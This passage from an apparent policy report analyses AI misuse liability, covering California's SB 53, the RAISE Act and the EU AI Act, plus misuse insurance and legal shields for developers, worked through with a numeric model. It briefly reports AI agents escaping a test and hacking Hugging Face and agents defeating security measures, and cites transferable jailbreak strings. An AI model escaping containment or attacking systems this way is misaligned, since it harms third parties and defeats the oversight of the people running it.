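The main AI disclosure laws include no such duty to victims and concentrate on the largest developers and the worst disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

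| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk information | Published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | Published safety plan | Risk assessment and safety documentation, mainly for regulators |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
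| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under both American state laws, the state collects penalties from developers who break the disclosure rules, for example by failing to report an incident or making false statements. Neither law gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue for their losses.

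California chose disclosure partly because a stricter bill had failed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which focused more on liability. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then added transparency requirements for the largest developers to SB 53, drawing on recommendations from experts the governor had convened (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

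Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that the government can check. This makes sense if regulators know too little to write good rules but waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous. It also makes the public depend heavily on what developers decide to look for.

Most of the misuse in the earlier examples would never produce an incident report under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The retired teacher's $30,000 loss and the injury to the single hospital patient fall far below those thresholds. The model must also do something on a short list, which includes giving expert help with a biological weapon or, without meaningful human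 oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft. An attack that a hacker directed closely might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

Developers don't have to report every serious incident caused by their own agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public heard about recent incidents from developers, hacked companies, researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

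Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks it was a mistake to choose a narrower law. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A developer may prefer a rule that applies to its competitors too, since a company that reports incidents voluntarily can look more dangerous than one that hides them.

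In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to implement two new laws on independent checks faster. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. His order mentioned agents that had defeated security measures and apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons. In November, his administration recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and giving the state power to shut down a model in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These recommendations are not yet law.

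### How disclosure could change a release

In the running example, the developer chooses basic release when λ is 0.25, and makes 250. Suppose a new law requires developers to tell victims which model the criminal used, and the share of victims who recover in full rises from one in four to two in five. This raises λ to 0.4, and the developer adds the safeguards because it now makes 228 with them and 220 without.

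Net social value rises from 100 to 180, and uncompensated harm to victims falls from 150 to 48. The law does this without telling the developer which safeguards to use, but it doesn't raise λ above 1/2, the threshold for early access to be worthwhile.

SB 53 probably has a much smaller effect on λ. Its incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so victims can't simply request them. The published plans could still help a victim prove carelessness if a developer promised a precaution and then skipped it. Even if a developer had to pay the full $1 million penalty after an incident that did $1 billion of damage, the penalty would add only 0.001 to λ.

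Reports could also work without lawsuits. A bank might read one and decide not to renew its contract, or a regulator might use one as grounds to demand safeguards. This depends on the bank or regulator understanding the report. A generic statement that misuse is possible would help them as little as the vague risk warnings in company filings help investors.

### When liability discourages honesty

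Disclosure and liability can work against each other. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models' dangers. Tests can help a developer prove that it was careful, but a victim's lawyer can also use them to show that the model could cause the harm and that the developer knew. Proof that it knew can also lead to punitive damages. From a narrow legal point of view, a developer may therefore be safest if it doesn't put the risks in writing.

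Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can often order them to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because the public relies heavily on developers to find the risks. Nobody else has comparable access to the models or as many people who understand them.

In the running example, if investigating and reporting misuse raises λ from 0.25 to 0.4, the developer's best profit falls from $250 million to $228 million. The developer would therefore lose $22 million by being honest, even though society would gain $80 million. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it from concealing misuse. If regulators discovered half of all concealment, the penalty would have to exceed $44 million. The EU's percentage fine could reach that level for a developer with more than about $1.5 billion in annual turnover, but only if regulators imposed the maximum.

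Cybersecurity offers some evidence that companies react this way. Schwarcz and Wolff report that after a cyberattack, the lawyers provided by insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record which security measures were in place, because an opponent could use the information in court. Insurers also involve lawyers early to keep findings out of later lawsuits. As a result, both the companies and everyone else learn less from the attack.

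The objection doesn't prove that liability silences developers. OpenAI published its June 2026 warning about biological threats when it already faced many lawsuits. Developers may disclose risks because their employees insist on it, or because they expect concealment, if discovered, to look worse than disclosure. But outsiders can see only the findings that developers publish, so they can't tell from a few frank reports how many tests developers never ran.

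Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, so evidence of it would matter less, though that evidence could still increase an award for suffering or lead to punitive damages. Victims would also still have to show that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability might even make developers more reluctant to collect evidence of causation, because such proof would cost them more.

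Lawmakers could keep a developer's incident analysis out of court while letting victims obtain the criminal's conversations with the model. American aviation law has a similar rule for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Victims who sue for damages can't use the board's accident reports as evidence, but they can use facts that its investigators uncovered.

Completely protecting a report would remove its effect on λ. In the running example, if victims could use neither the report nor the facts in it, λ would stay at 0.25 and the developer would keep the basic release. The report would still be useful if a regulator read it and ordered safeguards. Protected reporting therefore makes most sense alongside a regulator that can act, because otherwise the developer could report a problem privately and change nothing.

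Ramakrishnan would instead consider extra damages for developers that lose a lawsuit over harm they hadn't disclosed, or hadn't made reasonable efforts to discover. Suppose the developer in the running example stays silent and a quarter of victims still win. Without extra damages, it would make 260 − 20 = 240 with safeguards, or 250 without them. Adding 60% to the damages would reduce its best profit to 228, the same as it makes by reporting. Any larger addition would make reporting more profitable than staying silent.

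He also suggests extra damages for developers that don't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, those developers' directors could become personally liable. Personal liability might influence a director who has little reason to worry about a company fine. The extra damages would work less well for attacks that nobody traces to a model, because a victim must first win a lawsuit.

A duty to test before release deals with the problem earlier, because a developer that must test can't protect itself by staying ignorant or save money by skipping a test that might embarrass it. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to test, and that officials or independent experts should check that they do. This is a change from his 2024 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, which argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now says that dangerous abilities are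 emerging while the understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage.

The testers' independence would matter a great deal. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading testing organisations employ former staff of the big developers, some of whom probably still own shares in them. The organisations also rely on developers to grant access to models voluntarily, which gives them a reason not to publish anything that would end that access. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. Merely requiring developers to hire an auditor would leave it in place, because they could choose a friendly one, as software vendors did under the Common Criteria.

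Employees can reveal what neither a company nor its auditor reports. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learned that the company had concealed a test might not qualify.

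### After the weights are public

For a hosted model, the equivalent of a software flaw is often a trick that gets past its safeguards. The developer can block the trick for every user at once, so a short deadline is reasonable. But the same trick may also work on other companies' models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) showed that strings of text designed to defeat open-weight models could also defeat hosted models from other companies. Someone who finds such a trick should ideally warn all the affected companies before publishing it.

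A disclosure deadline has almost no effect once a model's weights are public, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Even if the developer releases a safer version, criminals can keep using the old one. Publishing another way around the safeguards may not add much danger either, because people can already remove them.

The people a model might be used against can still act. If researchers discover that an open-weight model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, they can warn the software's maker and give it a deadline for writing a patch. That deadline applies to the software's maker, not the AI developer, and hospitals still have to install the patch. Websites that distribute models can remove dangerous versions, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

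Incident reports are also rarer for open-weight models, because the developer may never learn of an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but when a criminal runs the model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the attack. A developer could therefore comply with the law and report nothing. For these models, the most useful disclosure is what the model can do without its safeguards, based on tests done while the developer can still decide not to release it.

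## Insurance against misuse claims

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people. If a misuse judgment would bankrupt a developer, a policy can ensure that victims still get some money. Insurance may also prevent misuse if the insurer requires precautions before covering the developer. But it can also give the developer less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays the claims.

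A policy pays only what the developer legally owes. The developer probably owes nothing to the retired teacher who lost $30,000 to a fraudster, so its insurer probably wouldn't pay her.

### Moral hazard

A shopkeeper with theft insurance has less reason to buy a better lock. If the insurer can't tell which locks its customers use, it has to charge careful and careless shopkeepers the same price, so buying a better lock doesn't lower a shopkeeper's premium.

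Trout lists the tools insurers use against moral hazard. They can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay the first part of each loss (the deductible), and inspect or monitor them. They can also refuse to cover anyone who doesn't meet their standards, or refuse to pay a customer who broke the policy's terms. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs engineers, inspects the plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

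Suppose, as before, that the harm in the running example comes from a rare attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The law makes the developer strictly liable and requires it to carry $60 billion of insurance. An insurer that can measure the risk, and only needs to break even, charges $60 billion times the chance of an attack. An insurer that can't measure it assumes the worst and charges 120 whatever the developer does. In millions of dollars:

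| Release | Chance of attack | Premium that tracks risk | Developer makes | Flat premium | Developer makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.2% | 120 | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| Safeguarded | 0.08% | 48 | 212 | 120 | 140 |
| Early access | 0.02% | 12 | 218 | 120 | 110 |

The developer chooses early access if the premium tracks risk and basic release if the premium is flat. Victims of an attack would receive $60 billion either way, but the attack is ten times as likely under the flat premium. The developer also makes less under the flat premium, 180 instead of 218, so it would have a reason to let the insurer's inspectors in if a good report lowered its premium.

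These figures exclude the developer's own $20 billion, which victims could also claim. Including it would widen early access's lead over safeguarded release from 6 to 18, but the developer would still choose basic release under the flat premium.

Insurance can even make a release worse. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for all the harm itself would choose early access. If it bought full cover at a flat premium, it would go back to basic release.

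The premium has to reflect risk fairly accurately, though not perfectly. If an insurer's discounts reflected three-quarters of the true difference in risk, adding safeguards would cost the developer 40 and lower the premium by 54, so the developer would add them. Early access would cost another 30 but lower the premium by only another 27, so the developer would release the model with safeguards but without early access.

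Deductibles are less useful against disasters. With a flat premium, the deductible would have to exceed $50 billion to make early access the developer's best choice, and this developer has only $20 billion. Refusing cover could work better. If insurance is compulsory and no insurer will cover anything riskier than early access, the developer has to choose early access or keep the model to itself. Insurers then need to know which precautions are worthwhile, but not exactly how much each one reduces the risk. Refusing cover fails if even one insurer will sell the policy without conditions.

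By Trout's estimate, the developer could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Together with the developer's own $20 billion, an accurately priced policy of that size would raise λ to 0.4, which is enough for safeguarded release but not for early access.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers have already tried to cover the cost of hacking. The first significant cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered very little, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Demand grew as breach-notification laws led to lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that most early policies covered only data breaches, because those were the incidents insurers had some figures for.

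In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a workshop on cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would also improve security by offering better terms to companies that protected themselves.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption but often didn't ask how well it had set it up. Since insurers could learn little about the real risk from the answers, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Suppose a hospital could spend $100,000 a year on security that would prevent $300,000 of expected losses. If it had full insurance and a premium based on its revenue, the hospital would pay the $100,000 and the insurer would keep the savings.

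A thorough inspection would have given insurers better information, but brokers and customers disliked intrusive checks. An insurer that insisted on them could lose business to one that only sent a form. Insurers also had little evidence about which precautions worked best.

In 2019 and 2020, claims rose sharply for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers hadn't expected the surge, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. CSIS adds that insurers who reimbursed ransoms had arguably helped finance the criminals.

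This verdict is hard to test against claims data because insurers' records often don't show which precautions a company had in place when it was attacked. Insurers eventually agreed on some minimum requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that demanding multi-factor authentication earlier might have limited the ransomware surge. That is plausible, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

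Cyber insurance hasn't compensated losses especially well either. Trout and colleagues report that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. The policies pay for between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy.

Studies of other risks are more favorable to insurers. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still once the monitoring started. Trout also finds that insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but had little benefit for frequent, minor pollution and sometimes made it worse.

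Trout and colleagues describe a much older programme in which American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to look for the causes of injuries. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although other medical improvements presumably helped.

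These results support the general idea that insurers can reduce harm. Evidence from storage tanks is weaker when applied to misuse, because hackers look for ways around an inspector's recommendations.

### Trout's case for insurance

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring developers to buy it. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company didn't fund it.

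Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger. He argues that insurance can still reduce harm if policyholders already have poor incentives, as he thinks AI developers do. They are racing for customers, competitors benefit from their safety research, and they may not have enough money to pay for a disaster. Young companies also tend to ignore unlikely disasters, and the developer most willing to race ahead probably underestimates them most.

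An insurer that covered every leading AI developer would gain from safety research that helped them all, so it may count benefits that a single developer would overlook. Similarly, a homeowner who fireproofs a roof also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to count their benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street does.

According to Trout's longer paper, insurers are likely to investigate more carefully when they sell a few large policies than when they sell thousands of small ones. They can set a rough price for routine losses and correct it as claims come in, but a single catastrophe could ruin them before they learned anything. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do better, especially mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders.

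Insurers also have more reason to prevent harm when liability is clear. If victims must prove negligence, an insurer can save money by hiring better lawyers instead of preventing harm. An insurer that covers the whole industry may even resist a new precaution, since courts could then expect every developer to adopt it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes, although insurers could still dispute causation.

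He is also less worried about missing data. Developers can test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very few accidents to learn from, but their estimate of about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor turned out to be roughly right. A government report put the figure at one in 20,000 years. Still, the models that criminals use change every few months, while a reactor's design stays the same for decades.

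Trout points out that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual form. He also notes that the business is profitable, so insurers must be pricing the total risk reasonably well. Profitability doesn't show that insurers prevent attacks, because they can also make a profit by raising prices or covering less.

He argues that even a crude premium would slow developers down, because it would rise as they grew. In the running example, whether it would do so depends on how the insurer sets the premium. A premium of 20% of earnings would leave the developer with 240 from basic release, 208 from safeguarded release and 184 from early access, so it would still choose basic release. No fixed percentage of earnings would change that order. A premium based on the number of users might change the developer's choice, because early access starts with fewer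 users.

### Trout's mandate

Trout doesn't expect a useful market for catastrophe insurance to develop by itself. Insurers would exclude the risk or charge too much, and developers that underestimated the danger wouldn't buy cover. The largest companies could use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can set money aside, but it is very unlikely to refuse cover to its parent.

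He proposes compulsory insurance, and his paper compares two versions. The one he considers worse would make many AI companies insure against many kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million and many exclusions. He thinks that under it insurers would compete for customers, make little effort to understand the risk and decline to cover catastrophes.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, which couldn't be a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures). The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological weapons. Trout hopes the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and says they could lend it engineers. If they didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies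 share the risk through a joint underwriting association. The nuclear industry uses both a mutual and a joint pool.

In the running example, premiums alone wouldn't persuade the developer to choose early access over basic release. A fair premium on $2 billion of cover would be 4 for basic release and 0.4 for early access, so the developer would save only 3.6 by choosing early access but give up 70 in earnings.

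Real premiums might be much higher, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit, even for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 6%, a $2 billion policy for basic release would cost $120 million. If the insurer reduced the price in proportion to the risk, the developer would face the same premiums as with $60 billion of fairly priced cover, and would choose early access.

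It would be unwise to rely on the extra charge, which might not last because a mutual returns its surplus to its members. The better hope is that the mutual would set conditions, such as testing the safeguards or giving banks early access, and refuse to insure developers that didn't meet them. But the developers would own the mutual. They would want to stop a competitor from causing an expensive disaster, but they would also want to keep the conditions cheap to meet.

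Victims would get some extra money, though $2 billion is only 2% of the loss in the example. The owners of a joint pool would have no interest in releasing the models, but Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent losses.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that greater liability would lead insurers to make most AI systems safer, and they want governments to collect incident reports first. They argue that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks 20 years ago, people would now know much more about which precautions work.

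Both sides want developers to report risks and incidents, and both worry about insurers whose lawyers keep damaging findings out of court. Neither expects an ordinary insurance market to deal with AI catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers may do well with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to count. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a specially designed insurer could learn to judge a developer's safeguards. Nobody has tried this, and the data that Schwarcz and Wolff want would make it easier to try.

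### Why crime is hard to insure

Insurers prefer accidental losses that follow a steady pattern. Criminals study the defences and change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Criminals' costs can also fall suddenly. A ransomware gang used to need a skilled team, which made small businesses hardly worth attacking. An analyst quoted by CSIS says that the cost of the team limited how many attacks were worthwhile, and that AI could largely remove that limit.

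Insurance can also attract crime, an effect economists call third-party moral hazard. A kidnapper may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom, and ransomware insurance raises the same concern. Insuring a developer against lawsuits is less likely to have this effect because the money goes to the victims rather than the criminal.

If a developer's insurer insists on strict safeguards, criminals may switch to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. The insurer then pays fewer claims and may conclude that its requirements worked, even though just as many people get hurt. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would notice when criminals moved between their models, which is a further argument for a mutual. But it still wouldn't see what criminals did with models from uninsured developers.

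Early access may also make insurers' work harder at first. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations, most insurers couldn't examine it to judge how dangerous it was. CSIS cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re which found that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer could avoid this by giving its insurer early access.

Misuse can also cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a criminal finds a trick that works against all of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.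 The insurer therefore has to keep far more money in reserve, and it charges customers for doing so.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, which makes this concern realistic. The concern also complicates the comparison with nuclear power. CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while one fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no regulator in common.

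### The market in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers asked American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies. In April, The Information reported that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers may not use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

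In January, a standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. By August, there were 2,369 records of the exclusion in force, and no state-licensed insurer offered replacement cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). In September, Rosanes (2026) warned in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that some businesses might have gaps in their cover that their brokers hadn't noticed.

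Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that could include a criminal's use of AI as well as the policyholder's. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

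For now, many victims of AI-assisted hacking can claim on a separate cyber policy if they have one. A company tricked into sending money to a fraudster may also need a crime policy, which most companies don't have.

A few insurers have started to sell policies written for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for failures such as false answers and poor performance, and AIUC, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. These products mainly serve businesses worried about mistakes by the AI tools they build or use, and would do little for a person robbed by someone using an insured company's AI.

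The leading developers have more insurance, but not much compared with what they could owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025. That would pay for 0.3% of the damage from the $100 billion attack in the running example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for developers of the most advanced models.

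Trout and colleagues are more hopeful in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026). Its 37 authors include academics and employees of AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't all endorse every claim. They estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They see exclusions as a sensible correction, provided insurers then offer proper AI cover.

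Businesses could buy billions of dollars of insurance against AI misuse claims by 2030 if insurers cooperate, according to one report. Insurers would need to pool incident data, agree on policy wording and safety standards, and keep testing customers' systems after selling a policy. Cyber insurers were slow to do most of this, and by the report's own account, competition discourages it.

AIUC estimates that reported incidents of misuse and harmful output roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of AI grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, though the data are noisy. Insurers can cover the growing number of incidents by charging according to usage, but the lower rate does not help the additional victims.

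The report also says that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, and that "insurance cannot replace law enforcement". It expects private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. For the larger ones, it suggests a mutual insurer for the leading developers, with governments paying for losses beyond what the mutual could bear.

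## Legal shields for developers

Some companies and lawmakers want to limit what developers can owe for misuse. Such limits lower λ, which normally makes a riskier release more attractive. But a legal shield can make releases safer if developers have to take precautions to qualify for it.

### Four kinds of protection

A safe harbour protects companies that meet a safety standard. The *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, a bill two U.S. senators introduced in August, would create one for car makers. If a car met the federal safety standards, nobody could sue its maker under judge-made law for failing to go beyond them.

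Other shields require only paperwork. For example, a company might have to publish a safety plan and a summary of its tests, but nobody would have to approve the plan.

A cap on damages leaves the company liable but limits how much it pays, as the nuclear liability law does. Suppose a strictly liable developer can afford to pay for the whole $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. With a cap above $50 billion, it would still choose early access. With a cap between about $33 billion and $50 billion, it would choose safeguarded release, and with a lower cap, basic release.

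Immunity blocks lawsuits even against careless companies, usually with a few exceptions. Section 230 gives websites immunity for what their users post, and a 2005 law gives it to gun makers.

### When a safe harbour helps

Suppose again that λ is 0.25, so the developer in the running example chooses basic release. A new law then protects any developer that installs the strong safeguards. Safeguarded release now earns the developer 260, because it no longer expects to pay 20 in damages, while basic release still earns 250. The developer therefore installs the safeguards.

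Victims can't recover any of the remaining 80 of harm, but as a group they are still better off than before, when they bore 150 of the 200.

The safe harbour works only if the developer has enough to fear without it. The developer makes 300 − 200λ from basic release, which is less than 260 only if λ exceeds 0.2. Lawsuits over misuse probably now add much less than 0.2 to λ, so a developer would have little reason to pay for safeguards in return for protection from them.

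If λ is already high, the same safe harbour can make matters worse:

| λ without the shield | Release without the shield | Release with the shield | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Basic | Basic | Stays at 200 |
| 0.25 | Basic | Safeguarded | Falls from 200 to 80 |
| 0.4 | Safeguarded | Safeguarded | Stays at 80 |
| 0.6 | Early access | Safeguarded | Rises from 20 to 80 |

At 0.4, the developer would have installed the safeguards anyway, so the shield's only effect is that victims lose the 32 they would have recovered. At 0.6, the shield gives the developer a reason to drop early access.

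Lawmakers could also make early access a condition of the shield, but at a λ of 0.25 the developer would refuse, because it would make 230 with the shield and 250 from an unprotected basic release. It would accept only if λ exceeded three-eighths. The threshold is the same under a negligence rule that requires early access, since both rules protect a developer that meets the standard. But a developer knows a safe harbour's standard in advance, while a jury applying negligence decides afterwards what was reasonable.

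If a legal shield requires only that the developer publish reports, the developer chooses basic release at any λ, and victims recover nothing. If publishing costs nothing, the developer keeps all its earnings whichever release it chooses, and basic release earns the most.

### Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball doubts that courts can set good standards for AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private organisations set them instead. A government commission would license several competing certifiers, each of which would write its own safety standards and audit developers about once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's standards would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people caused with their models.

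The shield wouldn't cover a developer's own conduct. If a developer's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, that company could still sue the developer. Consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would still apply, so Florida could use its consumer-protection law against OpenAI.

Developers would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The hospital patient whose doctors couldn't see her scans could therefore still sue, but her case would be harder to prove. It might not be enough to show that a reasonable developer would have closed the hacker's account after the first warning. She would have to show that leaving it open was grossly negligent.

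Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. He also thinks foreseeability would be a poor limit on AI liability, because almost everything people do involves intelligence, so a developer could foresee almost any kind of misuse.

The comparison works well for a chatbot that writes a few friendly letters for a fraudster. It is less convincing for an agent that spends 23 hours breaking into a company, because a phone company doesn't plan the fraud or make the calls. Ball also acknowledges that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America, so their protection comes with strict obligations.

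Ball has a stronger argument about cost. By most estimates, only about half of the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, while the federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. But that programme pays people from a fund, and his proposal doesn't include one.

Lawmakers could add a fund for victims, though it might not hold much. In the running example, with λ at 0.25, the developer makes only 10 more by joining than by staying out with a basic release, so it would stay out if it had to pay more than 10 into the fund. Even if victims received 85% of a payment of 10, they would still bear more than 70 of the 80 of harm.

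### Lenient certifiers

If certifiers compete for developers' business, they may compete by asking for less, as software evaluators did under the Common Criteria.

Ball proposes penalising developers for choosing a lax certifier. If the commission finds a certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier approved loses its legal shield. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that also approves careless ones. Ball admits this is a "blunt instrument", meant only for serious misconduct.

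It may also be too weak. Suppose a lenient certifier would approve basic release in the running example. The developer would make 300 with that certifier, or 260 with a strict one. If the commission revoked the licence and let victims sue over harm that had already happened, the developer's expected profit would fall to 250. The developer would therefore choose the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation was above 80%. If revocation applied only to future harm, the developer would have even less reason to avoid the lenient certifier.

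The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier that had approved most of the industry, because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. One remedy is to make each certifier post a bond that it would lose for serious negligence. The certifier would then risk money it already had, as well as future business.

To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in developers, keeping recent industry employees off their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

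When asked for a working example of competing private regulators, Ball pointed to the Alternative Investment Market in London. To list shares there, a company must hire a private adviser, who checks that it follows the rules and reports breaches to the stock exchange. Investors who don't trust the adviser can refuse to buy the shares, but the victims of AI misuse would have no say in which certifier a developer hired.

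Developers' choices between certification and ordinary tort law would mostly show which is cheaper for them, though Ball hopes they will show whether certification works better. In the running example, with a λ of 0.6, the developer would join a scheme that required only the safeguards, and society would be 30 worse off.

He is open to weaker versions of the shield. It could cover only smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage, leaving developers fully liable for larger ones. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. That might change little, because victims in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. Requiring stronger evidence than usual from victims would help developers more.

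### Two bills in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage.

The shield would apply only if the model caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways: someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus would qualify. A $2 billion attack on banks that a hacker directed closely would not, so the banks could still sue. The bill also would not affect the retired teacher or the hospital patient, because their losses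 are too small.

SB 3444 would protect developers from some of the largest claims but leave them exposed to smaller ones, which they can afford. Other proposals would do nearly the reverse. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers strictly liable for disasters of about this size. Ball's weaker version would keep them liable for large incidents but protect them from claims over small ones.

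To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model and, at release, published a report on its tests. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what it does to prevent them, how it protects the model's weights and, if it runs the model itself, how it will monitor use.

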